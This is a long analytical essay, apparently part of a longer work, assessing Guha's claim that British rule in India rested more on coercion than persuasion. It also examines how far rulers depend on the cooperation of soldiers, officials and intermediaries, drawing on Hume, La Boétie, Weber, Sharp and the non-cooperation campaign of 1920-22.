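Guha gives different judgements of how well persuasion worked. On page 61 he writes that one can hardly exaggerate the success of Improvement, which together with a good deal of force helped Britain keep Indian hostility under control. On page 95 he writes that the improvers failed to develop a strategy of persuasion effective enough to overcome the regime's sense of isolation. The passages are compatible if persuasion worked on the elite and failed with almost everyone else, and he says elsewhere that liberal culture hardly got beyond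 the upper layer of Indian society. But weighing persuasion overall still requires deciding how much a persuaded barrister counts against several thousand unpersuaded villagers. The answer may depend on whether one counts people or their influence over the government's ability to function.

They also leave it unclear whether P refers to rulers' efforts to persuade or to the results. A government that builds thousands of schools and convinces nobody has a high P if effort counts and a low one if results do. Guha lists Improvement policies by what the British were trying to do, but he explains the Raj's lack of hegemony by what they failed to achieve.

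Guha could answer some of this criticism. Anyone can tell that an ox is heavier than a hen without weighing either. He deliberately chose not to draw up an inventory, and false precision would not have improved his argument. He could also reply that his main claim compares two states run by the same ruling class. If officials in India used force in areas of life where officials in Britain did not, we can conclude without a unit of measurement that coercion had a larger share in India.

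The comparison with Britain is Guha's better reply, but it shows only that the British state was more persuasive at home than in India. It does not show that persuasion outweighed coercion in Britain and fell short of it in India. Persuasion could have outweighed coercion in both states, or in neither. To find out, an observer has to compare the two within each state, and the example of the ox and the hen helps with that only if the difference is very large.

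Guha's definition leaves open which people and years to judge and whose coercion to count, so anyone using it as a test must specify them. They should also decide in advance whether persuasion means trying to persuade people or succeeding, how to classify bribes and salaries, and whether force that rulers hold in reserve counts as much as force they use.

Even with perfect records, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between coercion and persuasion if they work better together than apart. Suppose that in a district of 100 households, nobody pays tax if the rulers use neither. With coercion alone 40 households pay, with persuasion alone 30 pay, and with both 90 pay. An observer who starts with coercion credits it with 40 households and persuasion with the 50 it adds, so P > C and the rulers have hegemony. An observer who starts with persuasion credits it with 30 and coercion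 with the 60 it adds, so C > P and the rulers lack hegemony.

The disagreement arises because 20 households pay only when the rulers use both coercion and persuasion, so the separate totals of 40 and 30 add up to 70 rather than 90. Splitting those 20 households equally would give coercion 50 and persuasion 40, but an equal split is a convention rather than a fact about the district. Guha's statement that the components constantly affect one another suggests he would have expected such households to be common.

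A practical way round this is to work out the result under every reasonable choice and see whether it changes. In the invented district it does, so the test is inconclusive there. If coercion alone had brought in 70 households, persuasion alone 10 and both together 90, coercion would have come out ahead from either starting point, by 70 to 20 or by 80 to 10. Guha's method can give a clear result for a regime as lopsided as that, and his conclusion about the Raj depends on the Raj having been that lopsided.

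## Did British rule in India fail the test?

Guha concludes that coercion outweighed persuasion in British India. He points to how the British acquired the country, the labour and military service they extracted from it, and the laws they made without consulting Indians.

### Conquest, forced labour and the law

The British themselves based their claim to rule on force. Philip Francis, who sat on the Company's governing council in Bengal in the 1770s, said that the only power in India was the power of the sword, and that the sword was British. Warren Hastings, the governor-general and his bitter rival, agreed and called the sword Britain's most valid claim. Guha accepts that the basis of British rule later broadened. As the Company settled into governing, its officials talked of order instead of conquest, and force had to coexist with institutions meant to produce consent. The conquest therefore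 shows how British rule began, but we need other evidence to establish what it rested on a century later.

Forced labour is part of that evidence. In Kumaun, where villagers carried baggage and hauled timber for no pay, the British had inherited the practice from the hill rajas. They gave it nearly the force of law, and the forest department made it an administrative routine. As the villagers resisted more stubbornly, officials came to treat the supply of labour as a problem of public order.

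The central government made the law that let tea planters in Assam hold labourers to their contracts. A contract lasted several years, and a recruiter could commit a labourer to one before the labourer knew what the work was. Guha quotes the government's admission that such conditions had no place in the ordinary law of master and servant, and that it had adopted them for the planters' benefit. Henry Cotton, who governed Assam as Chief Commissioner, kept evidence of the planters' abuses out of official reports and had runaways caught and returned, though he later changed his mind. The tea planters had support from both local officials and higher authorities, whereas indigo planters in Bengal had help from local magistrates but the higher authorities eventually turned against them.

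Military recruitment in the Punjab during the First World War was supposed to be voluntary, but according to Guha, every level of the administration helped force men to enlist, from the lieutenant-governor down to the village headmen. His evidence comes from two inquiries of 1919 and 1920, one by the government's Hunter Committee and one by the Congress. He thinks this campaign reached deeper into village society than perhaps any other British initiative.

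For roughly the first hundred years of British rule, Guha writes, the law consisted only of executive orders and regulations. Later legislatures were made up of officials and appointees, joined towards the end by a few Indians elected on a narrow franchise. By an estimate Guha considers inflated, the share of adults who could vote rose from 3 per cent under the constitution of 1919 to 14 per cent under that of 1935. Even then, the Viceroy and his executive kept control of strategic decisions. Until the end of the nineteenth century, the courts also applied one standard to whites and another to Indians. The poet Rabindranath Tagore complained that an Englishman who shot an Indian without provocation might seem as innocent as a lamb to his own community, which would regard hanging him as judicial murder.

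Some of this is less distinctive of India than Guha suggests. Until 1875, magistrates in Britain could imprison a worker for breaking an employment contract. The Assam system outlasted that law by decades, which supports his case. Military recruitment supports it less clearly, because Britain conscripted its own men from 1916, and on paper a British labourer then had less choice about joining the army than a Punjabi peasant. The important difference is that an elected Parliament had passed the British law, whereas officials in the Punjab beat men into enlisting when no law required it.

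His cases are also selective. Kumaun was a remote hill district, the plantations were unusual workplaces, and the Punjab campaign took place during a world war. Guha himself says that officials had given up forced labour in the central parts of British India but kept it in the hills and forests at the edges. The cases show that the British could coerce large numbers of people without getting anyone's agreement first. To show that coercion outweighed persuasion, Guha also has to show that persuasion was weak, and many historians thought it was strong.

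### The charge of "spurious hegemony"

In a part of *Dominance without Hegemony* headed "The Fabrication of a Spurious Hegemony", Guha argues that these historians went wrong by treating Indian politics as a single field, made up of British institutions and the Indians who took part in them. In one version, Western education had created this field, and in a later one, Indians entered it to compete for jobs and privileges. Either way, the historians assumed that people outside it had no politics worth recording, and they took a small educated class's dealings with the government to represent India's attitude to British rule.

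One of Guha's examples is Henry Dodwell, the historian who credited Western education with creating Indian nationalism. Dodwell openly called the government of India despotic, yet in the same book he wrote that after the mutiny of 1857 the rule of law had replaced the rule of force as the basis of the state. Guha asks what sort of rule of law this was, when Indians had almost no part in making the laws. He argues that the British thought so highly of their own legal system that they saw it even where it did not exist.

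He thinks historians have always had difficulty criticising a ruling culture from inside it. Kalhana, who wrote a chronicle of the kings of Kashmir in the twelfth century, was unusually critical for his time and believed that a historian should be as impartial as a judge. He noticed that the people had never risen up and killed the murderous king Mihirakula, and concluded that the gods had protected him. Because Kalhana believed that gods decided the fate of kings, he did not look for a reason among the king's subjects.

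Guha's charge fits Dodwell better than it fits the Cambridge historians. In Anil Seal's account, Indians collaborated to gain power and privilege. People can want these from a government they consider illegitimate, so describing collaboration as a bargain does not mistake it for consent. Guha's complaint that Seal left out the peasants is stronger, but the omission leaves their views unknown. They may have hated British rule, accepted it or given it little thought.

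### The case for a semi-hegemonic Raj

Bipan Chandra and Bhagwan Josh, historians at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, took a position between Guha and the historians he criticised, calling the Raj semi-hegemonic. It used force, but it also ran courts, held limited elections and tolerated newspapers and political parties for long periods. In their view, it depended on Indians believing that the British were both benevolent and invincible.

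The nationalist movement had to wear down both beliefs. Naoroji and other early critics attacked the first by arguing that British rule was making India poor. Gandhi's campaigns attacked the second by showing Indians that they could defy the government, as crowds openly broke the law and went willingly to prison. This account also explains why the Congress kept suspending its campaigns. Chandra saw the pauses as part of a long contest for opinion, when the movement recovered its strength and prepared for the next campaign.

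Some of the best evidence for this view is in Guha's own book. He mentions peasants who asked "Mother Victoria" for protection, rebels who imagined God as a white man writing like a court clerk, and people who rose against their landlords and appealed to the government for help. He treats these as paradoxes of colonial politics, but they are also signs that some people far below the educated elite expected justice from the British. Tagore recalled that he and other new graduates had once looked on Europeans as gods who would keep helping them forever, a faith he had lost by the 1890s.

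The Punjab could serve as evidence for either side. *Introduction for Labors of Division* uses the term "colonial benevolence" for the way British officials talked about the province. They pointed to moderate land taxes, laws protecting peasants, new canals and army jobs. Guha takes some of his worst examples of coercion from the Punjab, but the British also had an unusually good claim to have improved people's lives there. Still, "colonial benevolence" describes what officials said about themselves, and a peasant might have been glad of a canal without concluding that the people who built it were entitled to rule him.

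Only the belief in British benevolence counts towards hegemony, because it gave people a reason to want the British to stay. Belief in British invincibility gave them a reason not to fight, but they could hold it and still hate their rulers. It was the effect of coercion that the British did not have to use, and it made the British what Hobsbawm called unavoidable rulers, without making them leaders. If the Raj rested mostly on its reputation for winning, "semi-hegemonic" is too generous.

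The table lists the evidence that each side would need.

| Kind of evidence | What Guha needs | What Chandra and Josh need |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions, songs and stories | People praise the government to officials but seldom among themselves | People praise it among themselves too |
| Quiet districts | Districts are quiet where troops are near or people remember a recent punishment | Districts are also quiet where the state is weak |
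| Nationalist organisers' reports | Villagers already resent the government and hold back from fear | Villagers have to be talked out of trusting the government |
| Events that discredit British benevolence but leave British force intact | People go on obeying much as before | Obedience declines |

The last row would be the most useful for deciding between them, because it separates the two beliefs. The Amritsar massacre of 1919 comes close to such an event. It badly damaged the idea of British benevolence and, if anything, made British force more visible. The first nationwide campaign of non-cooperation followed in 1920, as Chandra and Josh would expect. However, prices had risen steeply during the war, many Indian Muslims were angry about the Allies' treatment of the Ottoman caliph, and the Congress had a new leader in Gandhi. Any of these might have led people to protest even without the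 massacre.

In 1942, by contrast, military defeat did more harm to Britain's reputation for invincibility than to its reputation for kindness. Japan captured Singapore in February and had driven the British out of most of Burma by May. In August the arrest of the Congress leaders set off the most serious rising since 1857, which suggests that fear had been keeping some people quiet. Together the two episodes make it likely that belief in British strength and belief in British kindness both mattered, though neither episode shows how many Indians held these beliefs.

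### Chibber's objection and Chatterjee's reply

Guha also believed that in Europe the bourgeoisie, the capitalist class, had won the right to speak for all of society, in England in the 1640s and in France in 1789. He took this standard from Marx, who contrasted the French revolutionaries with the Germans of 1848. The French abolished feudal obligations in a single day, three weeks after the fall of the Bastille, while the German bourgeoisie left them in place and abandoned the peasants who should have been its allies. Guha thought that capitalists in India, both British and Indian, had behaved more like the Germans.

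Vivek Chibber, a sociologist at New York University, attacked this comparison in his book *Postcolonial Theory and the Specter of Capital* (2013) and again that April in a debate with Partha Chatterjee. *Vivek Chibber-Partha Chatterjee Debate at the Historical Materialism Conference, 2013* (Chacko, 2013) summarises the debate. Chibber said that Guha's understanding of European history was fictional. He argued that the bourgeoisie governed as an oligarchy for about the first 150 years of capitalism in the West, and that ordinary people later forced it to accept democracy. *Review of Vivek Chibber's Postcolonial Theory and the Specter of Capital* quotes his complaint that Guha had adopted "the bourgeoisie's own vision of its past". On Chibber's account, Indian capitalists did not fall short of their European predecessors, because the Europeans had not tried to win popular consent either.

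Chatterjee replied that Chibber had misunderstood the book. According to Chacko, he argued that Guha was criticising what liberal historians claimed about Europe and India, not writing a history of the European revolutions. Chatterjee also thought it wrong to compare twentieth-century India with seventeenth-century England. The Indians who took power in 1947 justified themselves by the higher standards of their own century, and Guha judged that they had failed to meet them. In *A response to Vivek Chibber*, Chattopadhyaya agrees with Chatterjee that the accuracy of the European history did not matter to Guha's critique.

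Chibber (2014) answers in *Subaltern Studies Revisited* by quoting Guha, who criticises the Indian bourgeoisie for failing to match "the heroism of the European bourgeoisie". This would be a strange criticism if Guha regarded that heroism as a liberal myth. Chibber also searched Guha's book for comparisons with mid-twentieth-century Britain and found none.

Chibber is right about what Guha wrote. One of the passages he quotes is ambiguous, because the sentence about the triumphs of 1648 and 1789 begins by reporting what liberal historians presume. But Guha makes the remark about heroism in his own voice, and he states in his preface that the British state at home was hegemonic. Aditya Nigam, a political theorist who welcomed Chatterjee's reply as a demolition of Chibber, still conceded part of the point in the discussion below Kafila's *Partha Chatterjee on Subaltern Studies, Marxism and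 Vivek Chibber*, where he counted Guha among the Marxists whose theory had not caught up with historians' work on the bourgeoisie.

Chatterjee's reply is more useful for repairing Guha's argument. Guha could have held British officials to the principles they professed without claiming that Britain had lived up to them. His evidence about India, such as what officials did in the Punjab in 1917, doesn't depend on what happened in Europe. But he would lose much of the contrast between the British state at home and the one in India, which was his best answer to the problem of measurement. He could still draw that contrast for the later period. By the 1920s, every man over 21 in Britain could vote and governments changed at elections, while in India only about 3 per cent of adults had the vote.

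### States that fail at their founding

If Chibber is right, many states now regarded as settled would also have failed the test when they were new. In England in 1750, two generations after the revolution of 1688, only a small minority of men could vote, and Parliament kept making more crimes punishable by death. An observer applying Guha's definition might well have concluded that coercion outweighed persuasion. Yet it would be odd to call that revolution an unfinished takeover, because the state it produced taxed, borrowed and fought more effectively than almost any of its rivals.

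So failing the test early is weak evidence that a takeover is incomplete, since most new states give few people a say. Later events are more informative. British workers who demanded the vote wanted a place in the British state, and the state became more secure when it gave them one. The Raj could make only limited concessions of this kind, because Indians who gained full control of the government could end British rule, as they did in 1947. This difference between domestic and foreign rulers holds even if the bourgeoisie never had a heroic past.

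The difference can take a very long time to show, however. Britain took 230 years to get from the revolution of 1688 to the reform that gave all British men the vote in 1918, which is longer than British rule in India lasted. Someone who had compared the British state with the colonial state in India after the first fifty years of each might not have been able to tell which would eventually win its people over.

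### The nationalist elite

Guha applied the same verdict to the Indians who replaced the British. Gohain (2012) explains in *Rethinking Hegemony* that Guha wanted a concept of hegemony that would show the elite character of both colonial rule and the nationalist struggle. Guha argues that large areas of the people's lives never came under the leadership of the Congress, although it claimed to speak for the nation.

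The Swadeshi movement of 1903 to 1908, a campaign against the partition of Bengal, is one of Guha's main cases. Nationalists urged people to boycott British goods and enforced the boycott partly by threatening offenders with the loss of caste or refusing to deal with them. The movement's leaders, Tagore among them, appealed to dharma as a principle that could unite the country. Guha writes that this Hindu language instead divided Hindus from Muslims, high castes from low and landed families from peasants. He is equally harsh about Indian industrialists. In a passage Chibber quotes, he says they tried to settle their conflict with the workers "by discipline rather than by persuasion".

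This makes hegemony very hard to achieve. India held its first general election with universal adult suffrage in 1951 and 1952, and the Congress won a large majority of seats. If a party can do that and still lack hegemony, an observer needs to know what would be enough. Guha could reply that people may vote for a party without making its programme their own, but that is equally true of voters in Britain, whose state he considered hegemonic.

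In a 2008 article on democracy and economic change, Chatterjee revised the picture for independent India. He argued that large corporations had won hegemony over the urban middle classes, while most other Indians bargained with the state, for example to keep a house on land they did not legally own. The early Subaltern Studies volumes had described peasants for whom the state was a distant power, but Chatterjee thought government agencies had since become part of everyday life in the villages. So a single verdict on a whole country may be too crude.

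"Hegemony without dominance", the reverse of Guha's title, is a contradiction by his definitions, but in Gramsci's sense it describes a movement that leads people before it controls a government. The Congress of the early 1930s is a plausible example. Tens of thousands of people went to prison in its campaigns, which suggests that it had a good deal of consent while the British still commanded the police and the army. Guha would dispute how far down Indian society its leadership reached.

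### Which part of the verdict survives

Guha's description of the Raj is better supported than his explanation of it. The British took India by force, kept the power to coerce Indians without their agreement, and gave most of them no vote. They persuaded mainly a small elite, whose support was conditional. Chandra and Josh show that some Indians outside this elite also had faith in British justice, so Guha probably underestimated the role of persuasion. Chibber refutes his account of a European bourgeoisie that had popular consent from the start.

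His inequality, with coercion greater than persuasion, is plausible for the Raj as a whole but unproven, and it may not hold for every province and decade. If a conquest is complete only when most of the conquered consent, a much safer claim is that nobody has shown that the British completed theirs at any date between 1765 and 1947. The British never asked most Indians whether they consented.

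## Whose acceptance counts: subjects, intermediaries or the rulers' own staff

The British could rule without asking most Indians for their consent because they needed little from them. They needed far more from the soldiers, clerks and headmen who carried out their orders. A completion test based on whether "the governed" accept their rulers therefore has to specify which of the governed must accept them.

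### How few the British were

The Indian Civil Service supplied the Raj's district officers, its senior secretaries and many of its judges. According to Ewing's *Administering India*, it never had more than 1,200 members, and nearly all of them were British until the twentieth century. India had about 294 million people in March 1901, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Report on the Census Of India, 1901*, or at least 245,000 for each member of the service. Excluding the roughly 62 million who lived in the princes' states, which the British did not govern directly, there were about 193,000 people for each member.

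The whole British population was small too. According to Open's *The colonial core of the steel frame*, 31,000 Britons lived in India in 1805, 22,000 of them in the army. By 1931 there were 168,000, with 60,000 in the army and police and 4,000 in civil government, while India's total population had reached about 353 million. Many of the British were in no position to govern. The 1921 census counted 156,637 Europeans in British India, a total that includes Armenians according to Hansard (1930), the official record of debates in Parliament. Nearly two-fifths of those counted were women and children.

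In early 1857 the armies in India had roughly 45,000 European soldiers and 230,000 Indian ones. After that year's mutiny, a royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the war secretary, looked into how many British troops India needed. In an answer in Hansard (1930), William Wedgwood Benn, the Secretary of State for India, gave the proportions of British and Indian troops laid down in 1859, which covered only cavalry and infantry. He thought them hard to compare with those of 1930, when the army also had tanks and aircraft.

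| Comparison | British to Indians |
|---|---|
| Indian Civil Service at its largest, and the population of 1901 | 1 to 245,000 |
| All Britons in India, and the population of 1931 | 1 to 2,100 |
| Britons in the army and police, and the population of 1931 | 1 to 5,900 |
| Soldiers, early 1857 | 1 to 5 |
| Cavalry and infantry in the Bengal Army, as laid down in 1859 | 1 to 2 |
| Cavalry and infantry in the Madras and Bombay Armies, as laid down in 1859 | 1 to 3 |
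| Whole army, 1930 | 1 to 2.4 |

The British were too few to collect the taxes, staff the courts and keep order by themselves. But the Indians they depended on were also a small minority. Copland's figure of several hundred thousand Indians in government jobs includes soldiers, and even a million would have been only 0.4 per cent of a population of 250 million. India also had well over half a million villages, and a headman, an accountant and a watchman in each would add perhaps two million people. On these rough figures, little more than one Indian in a hundred did the Raj's work, and the Raj needed the rest to pay taxes and stay peaceful.

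The ratios also leave out weapons and reinforcements. A few hundred men with artillery can hold off a much larger force that has none, and Britain could send more troops by sea, as it did in 1857.

### The army of 1857

The mutiny showed that the Indians whose support the British most needed were their own soldiers. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, thinks the civilian rebellion would almost certainly not have happened without them. He argues that most of the Company's Bengal Army mutinied over conditions of service, and that the sepoys, its Indian infantrymen, used caste to disguise professional grievances. In the more familiar account, the sepoys refused to bite cartridges greased with cow fat, which offended Hindus, and pig fat, which offended Muslims.

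If he is right, the worst crisis of British rule before the 1940s began as a quarrel between the rulers and their own staff. Peasants in much of northern India may have resented the British just as strongly in 1856, but the government could survive their resentment as long as the army obeyed.

However, soldiers' attitudes probably cannot be separated so neatly from those of their home villages. David argues against historians who regard the sepoys as part of peasant society, under the same economic and religious pressures as their families. Even John Kaye, a Victorian historian who blamed much of the trouble on slack discipline, thought the sepoy shared the feelings of large classes of his countrymen. An army of foreigners would have been less exposed to those feelings, but the British could not afford one large enough to replace the Indian army. What villagers thought therefore still mattered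 to the British, because it could influence the soldiers.

The British put the mutiny down with the help of other Indians. The Madras and Bombay Armies mostly stayed loyal, and officials in the Punjab, which the Company had conquered only eight years earlier, raised 34,000 new men. With the older units and the police, the Punjab force reached 58,815. A dispatch in The London Gazette of June 1859 records that the province's Chief Commissioner wanted to keep Punjabis from seeing "that the physical force in the country" was on their side. The dispatch also records that the troops came from groups that differed in religion, birthplace, habits and dialect.

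Afterwards the British made another mutiny harder to win by raising the proportion of British soldiers and keeping most of the artillery in European hands. In Hansard for 1865, a minister put the European artillery at between 12,000 and 13,000 men. Small groups of Indian gunners, each in charge of two or three guns, remained in places where the government thought the sun too dangerous for white troops. The British also made concessions in Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858, which promised to respect the princes' rights and not to interfere in religion. The princes and the soldiers had the most to gain from these promises and could also do the British the most harm.

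### The case for refusal

Long before the Raj, around 1548, a French student of about eighteen, Étienne de La Boétie, asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated 1942) why a million people would put up with a tyrant who had only two eyes and two hands. He answered that the people supplied the rest, including the eyes that spied on them and the feet that trampled their cities. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed", he told them. He argued that they did not need to fight the tyrant or take anything from him, only to stop giving him their support.

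La Boétie makes an exception for conquest. When war forces a nation to serve, as it forced Athens to serve the Thirty Tyrants, he finds its obedience sad but not surprising. He is puzzled that the obedience continues. He thinks that the first generation submits to force and that their children obey without regret because they have never known anything else. On this account, obedience that began with conquest can come to look like consent, even if nobody has weighed the rulers' claims and accepted them.

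Later in the essay he gives a different explanation. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, six thousand under the six hundred, and below these perhaps millions are tied to the tyrant through the same chain. Eventually almost as many people gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. Resolve may be enough for a population that shares an interest in refusing, but his advice is much harder to follow when a large part of the population would lose its living.

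Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the argument its best-known form. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he writes that force is always on the side of the governed, because there are more of them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He says all government rests on three opinions. The first is that government brings general advantages and that the existing one is as good as any other people could easily set up. The second is that the rulers have a right to power. The third is a settled belief about who has a right to property.

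What Hume calls "opinion of interest" can amount to very little. People hold this opinion even if they think their government is bad, as long as they believe that any attempt to replace it would end in chaos. A ruler could encourage it by governing well or by destroying every alternative. Hume also allows that the opinion need not be general. It gives a government great security if it prevails among most people "or among those who have the force in their hands". In his example, a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the slave soldiers who guarded him, "like men, by their opinion".

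J. R. Seeley, professor of history at Cambridge, applied similar reasoning to India in *The Expansion of England* (1883). He thought that foreigners could hardly be said to have conquered India, since most of the conquering soldiers were Indians. On this view, the empire could end without a war. If Indians merely came to think it shameful to help the foreigner keep his dominion, he wrote, the empire would almost cease to exist from that day, because two-thirds of its garrison was Indian. His condition is demanding, because the feeling has to reach the soldiers and be strong enough to make them give up their pay.

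Gandhi went further in *Hind Swaraj*, a dialogue between an impatient Reader and an Editor who speaks for Gandhi. The book grew out of talks with a friend in London in 1909, according to Rothermund's *Gandhi's Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto*. The Editor claims that Indians gave India to the English, rather than the English taking it. Indians bought the Company's goods and worked for its officers, and princes called in its army against one another. He says the sword is useless for holding India, and that Indians keep the English there out of "base self-interest", because they like English commerce. He compares blaming the English for this to blaming the seller of a drug for one's own habit.

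Gandhi was right that the Company could not have conquered India without Indian help. His claim about how the British stayed is weaker, and he partly contradicts it two chapters later, when the Editor says that the English could not have such a hold on India without the railways. One of the most important ways railways strengthen a government is by letting it move a small number of troops quickly to wherever there is trouble. If the hold depended on that, force helped the British keep India.

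His "self-interest" also covers two attitudes that Hume separates. A merchant may think that British rule is good for trade and so for the country, which is a form of consent. A clerk may think British rule is ruinous and still want his salary. Hume calls the clerk's motive an expectation of particular rewards, and argues that it cannot be where a government's authority comes from, because nobody expects rewards from people who don't yet have power. Such an expectation can still help keep a government in power.

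Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who drew heavily on Gandhi, gave the argument its most systematic form. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) he lists the sources of rulers' power, including authority, people who will work for them, skills, material resources and the ability to punish. Each depends on obedience. A minister who wants to imprison strikers needs police to arrest them, clerks to keep the files and guards to lock the doors, any of whom can refuse. If enough of them do, the minister is left with only his own two hands, like the tyrant La Boétie describes.

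Sharp recognises that people obey from habit, fear and self-interest as well as from a sense of duty. But he argues that even people who obey from fear are making a choice, because they prefer obedience to punishment. In that sense he considers all obedience voluntary, and he sometimes calls it consent. This idea is useful to an organiser, who has to persuade frightened people that they have a choice, but it is a poor guide to whether they accept their rulers. A shopkeeper who pays a gang protection money, for example, can choose to pay without accepting the gang's right to demand it.

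### Non-cooperation, 1920 to 1922

The Congress adopted Gandhi's plan of non-cooperation in September 1920 and confirmed it in December. Supporters were to give up British titles and boycott the law courts, government schools and new legislative councils. A boycott of foreign cloth became a large part of the campaign. In the last and most dangerous stages, Indians were to resign from the government and the army and refuse to pay taxes. Gandhi said India could have swaraj, or self-rule, within a year.

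Most of the people whose help the British valued most kept giving it. By early 1921 only about two dozen of more than 5,000 title-holders had returned their titles, and fewer than 200 lawyers had stopped practising, although they included some of the most eminent in the country. Many voters stayed away from the council elections of November 1920, but candidates stood for nearly every seat and the councils met. The value of foreign cloth imports fell by more than two-fifths the following year, but merchants had a second reason to join that boycott, because the falling rupee had made imports expensive.

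The government tolerated much of this for months, but it was less tolerant of appeals to the army. In July 1921 a conference at Karachi declared that Islam forbade Muslims to serve in the army, and in September the authorities arrested the brothers Muhammad and Shaukat Ali, who had led the conference. A court sentenced them to two years in prison. The regiments did not mutiny, and most of the police stayed at their posts.

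Refusal sometimes worked where villagers could agree on a single demand. In the Midnapore district of Bengal, they refused to pay rates to new local boards, and the government withdrew the boards. By early 1922 perhaps 30,000 people across India were in prison, and Gandhi was about to lead villagers at Bardoli in Gujarat in refusing to pay land tax. That February, a crowd at Chauri Chaura in northern India burned down a police station and killed 22 policemen. Gandhi called off the campaign, and the British arrested him a month later.

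The campaign therefore never tried the refusals that mattered most to the argument. The outcome is consistent with Seeley's prediction, because the soldiers never came to think their service shameful enough to leave it. It fits less well with the more optimistic claim that Indians had only to stop serving, because getting everyone to stop at once was evidently much harder than wanting to stop. Hundreds of thousands of people wanted the British to go and had an exceptionally talented leader and a plan, but after a year and a half the government still had its army and most of its revenue.

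### Robinson's intermediaries and Weber's staff

The British historian Ronald Robinson proposed a narrower theory in his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. He held that European empires depended on bargains with local intermediaries, such as princes, landlords, chiefs, merchants and officials. The Europeans offered protection, trade, offices or help against rivals. In return, the intermediaries kept order and delivered taxes and labour that Europeans could not have obtained at an acceptable cost. Robinson thought that colonial rulers left, or had to leave, when they ran out of people willing to make these bargains.

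Each intermediary had to maintain relationships with both the British and his own community. A headman who got too little from the British had no reason to help them, while one who demanded too much from his village on their behalf might lose the standing that made him useful. Ordinary people could therefore affect the empire without ever dealing with it, by making it impossible for intermediaries to do their job. The British needed ordinary people only to keep following the headman, whether or not they approved of the British or even had an opinion about them.

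Robinson's theory fits the figures for India better than Gandhi's does, and it explains why the British spent so much effort on landlords and princes. But Guha complained that Seal left out the peasants, and the same complaint applies to Robinson, who says more about what intermediaries wanted than about why anyone obeyed them. When the British bargained with landlords who coerced their tenants, they gained the landlords' force as well as their influence.

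The German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguishes subjects from staff more sharply. He studies rule by command, in which particular people are likely to obey particular orders. Ruling a large population this way normally requires an administrative staff. He observes that every system of authority tries to make people believe it is legitimate, and that this belief is normally needed because custom, affection, ideals and material advantage are not reliable enough, even together.

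He then describes a case in which rulers don't need their subjects' belief. If the ruler and his staff plainly share an interest against the subjects, and the subjects are helpless, the rulers may be so secure that they can "drop even the pretence of a claim to legitimacy". He mentions bodyguards, Rome's praetorians, and the red and white guards of the civil wars of his own time. Subjects in this position submit because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative, which in the terms used for India is acquiescence without consent.

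Weber says that the basis of the staff's loyalty still makes a great difference to how such a regime works, and that a staff held together only by material interest is relatively unstable. This agrees with Hume on the mamelukes and with La Boétie, who thought courtiers less free than peasants because a peasant only had to do as he was told, while a courtier had to guess what the tyrant wanted and wear himself out supplying it. Rulers need more goodwill from people whose initiative they depend on than from people who only owe them a fixed payment twice a year.

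The Raj only partly resembled Weber's extreme case. Its subjects were poor, divided and, after 1857, mostly unarmed, but they were not helpless, and the British never dropped their claim to be legitimate. Most of the staff also came from the subject population, and sepoys' families paid the land tax, whereas the praetorians could gain from a regime that robbed everyone else.

### Cooperation without consent

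All these writers show that rulers need cooperation, meaning collaboration from some people and acquiescence from most others. Some of them, or their readers, wrongly infer from this that rulers need consent. The first problem with this inference is that rulers can need a group's cooperation without needing that of each member. The government of British India would have collapsed if every clerk had resigned on the same morning, but it would have replaced a single clerk who resigned. The British therefore needed the agreement of hardly any individual clerk.

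Pay is the simplest way to get cooperation without agreement. S. N. Sen, who wrote the Indian government's official history for the centenary of the mutiny, held that the sepoy enlisted for his bread. David quotes him adding that such a man was bound sooner or later to recoil from holding down his own country for foreigners. Sen may be right, but despite earlier mutinies at Vellore in 1806 and Barrackpore in 1824, the Company ruled largely through paid Indian soldiers for a hundred years after Plassey. An arrangement that Weber would call "relatively unstable" can therefore last a century. Pay was not the only motive, since sepoys also spoke of being true to their salt, a duty of loyalty to whoever fed them. A man could feel that duty and have no view on whether Britain was entitled to India.

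Fear can also secure obedience, although Hume has a good argument that it cannot do so alone. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength. If others fear him, it must be because someone will carry out his threats, and the people who carry them out can't all be acting from fear of his strength either. Hume concludes that the tyrant's further power must rest on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". The second possibility weakens this conclusion considerably, because each guard may obey for fear that the others will punish him if he doesn't. They could all despise the ruler and still obey him, as long as each is unsure of the others.

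Ordinary subjects face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a district has 1,000 taxpayers, and the government can punish 50 of them a year for refusing to pay. All 1,000 think the government has no right to the money, and each would refuse if the risk of punishment were below one in ten. Anyone who refuses alone is certain to be punished, so nobody starts. If all 1,000 refused together, each would run a risk of only one in twenty, and they would go on refusing. But for that to happen, more than 500 people have to refuse at about the same time, and each has to believe that the others will. The district can therefore pay in full every year even though nobody consents, and payment can stop within a week if people come to expect that enough others will refuse, even if their opinion of the government is unchanged.

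The example assumes that people know the government can punish only 50, and rulers have good reason to keep them unsure of that. Newspapers, parties and meetings help people find out what others think, which is one reason organised opposition worries governments more than private grumbling. Differences of language and religion make agreement harder. This helps explain why the Chief Commissioner was anxious about the Punjab. His 58,815 men already had the physical force, and by his own account they obeyed partly because they had not noticed this.

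As long as their staff are people rather than machines, rulers have to care what at least some of the governed think. They must keep enough soldiers and officials at work and prevent the rest from refusing together. Agreement makes both tasks easier, because someone who believes in the government will serve it even when his pay is late and nobody is watching. This gives rulers a reason to want consent, especially from their staff, but it is a much weaker reason to say that they have conquered nothing until they get it.

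## How to tell acceptance from mere compliance

A district where people pay their taxes because they expect everyone else to pay looks just like one where people think the taxes are fair. Quiet is therefore poor evidence of consent. It shows that people acquiesce, but they may do so because they approve of their rulers, fear them, see no alternative or have never given the matter much thought. Guha accused historians of mistaking collaboration for consent, and silence is even easier to mistake for it. Researchers have tried to avoid this mistake by living in villages, watching public rituals, modelling how revolts spread and designing surveys that let people answer without revealing their own views.

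### Resistance in a Malaysian village

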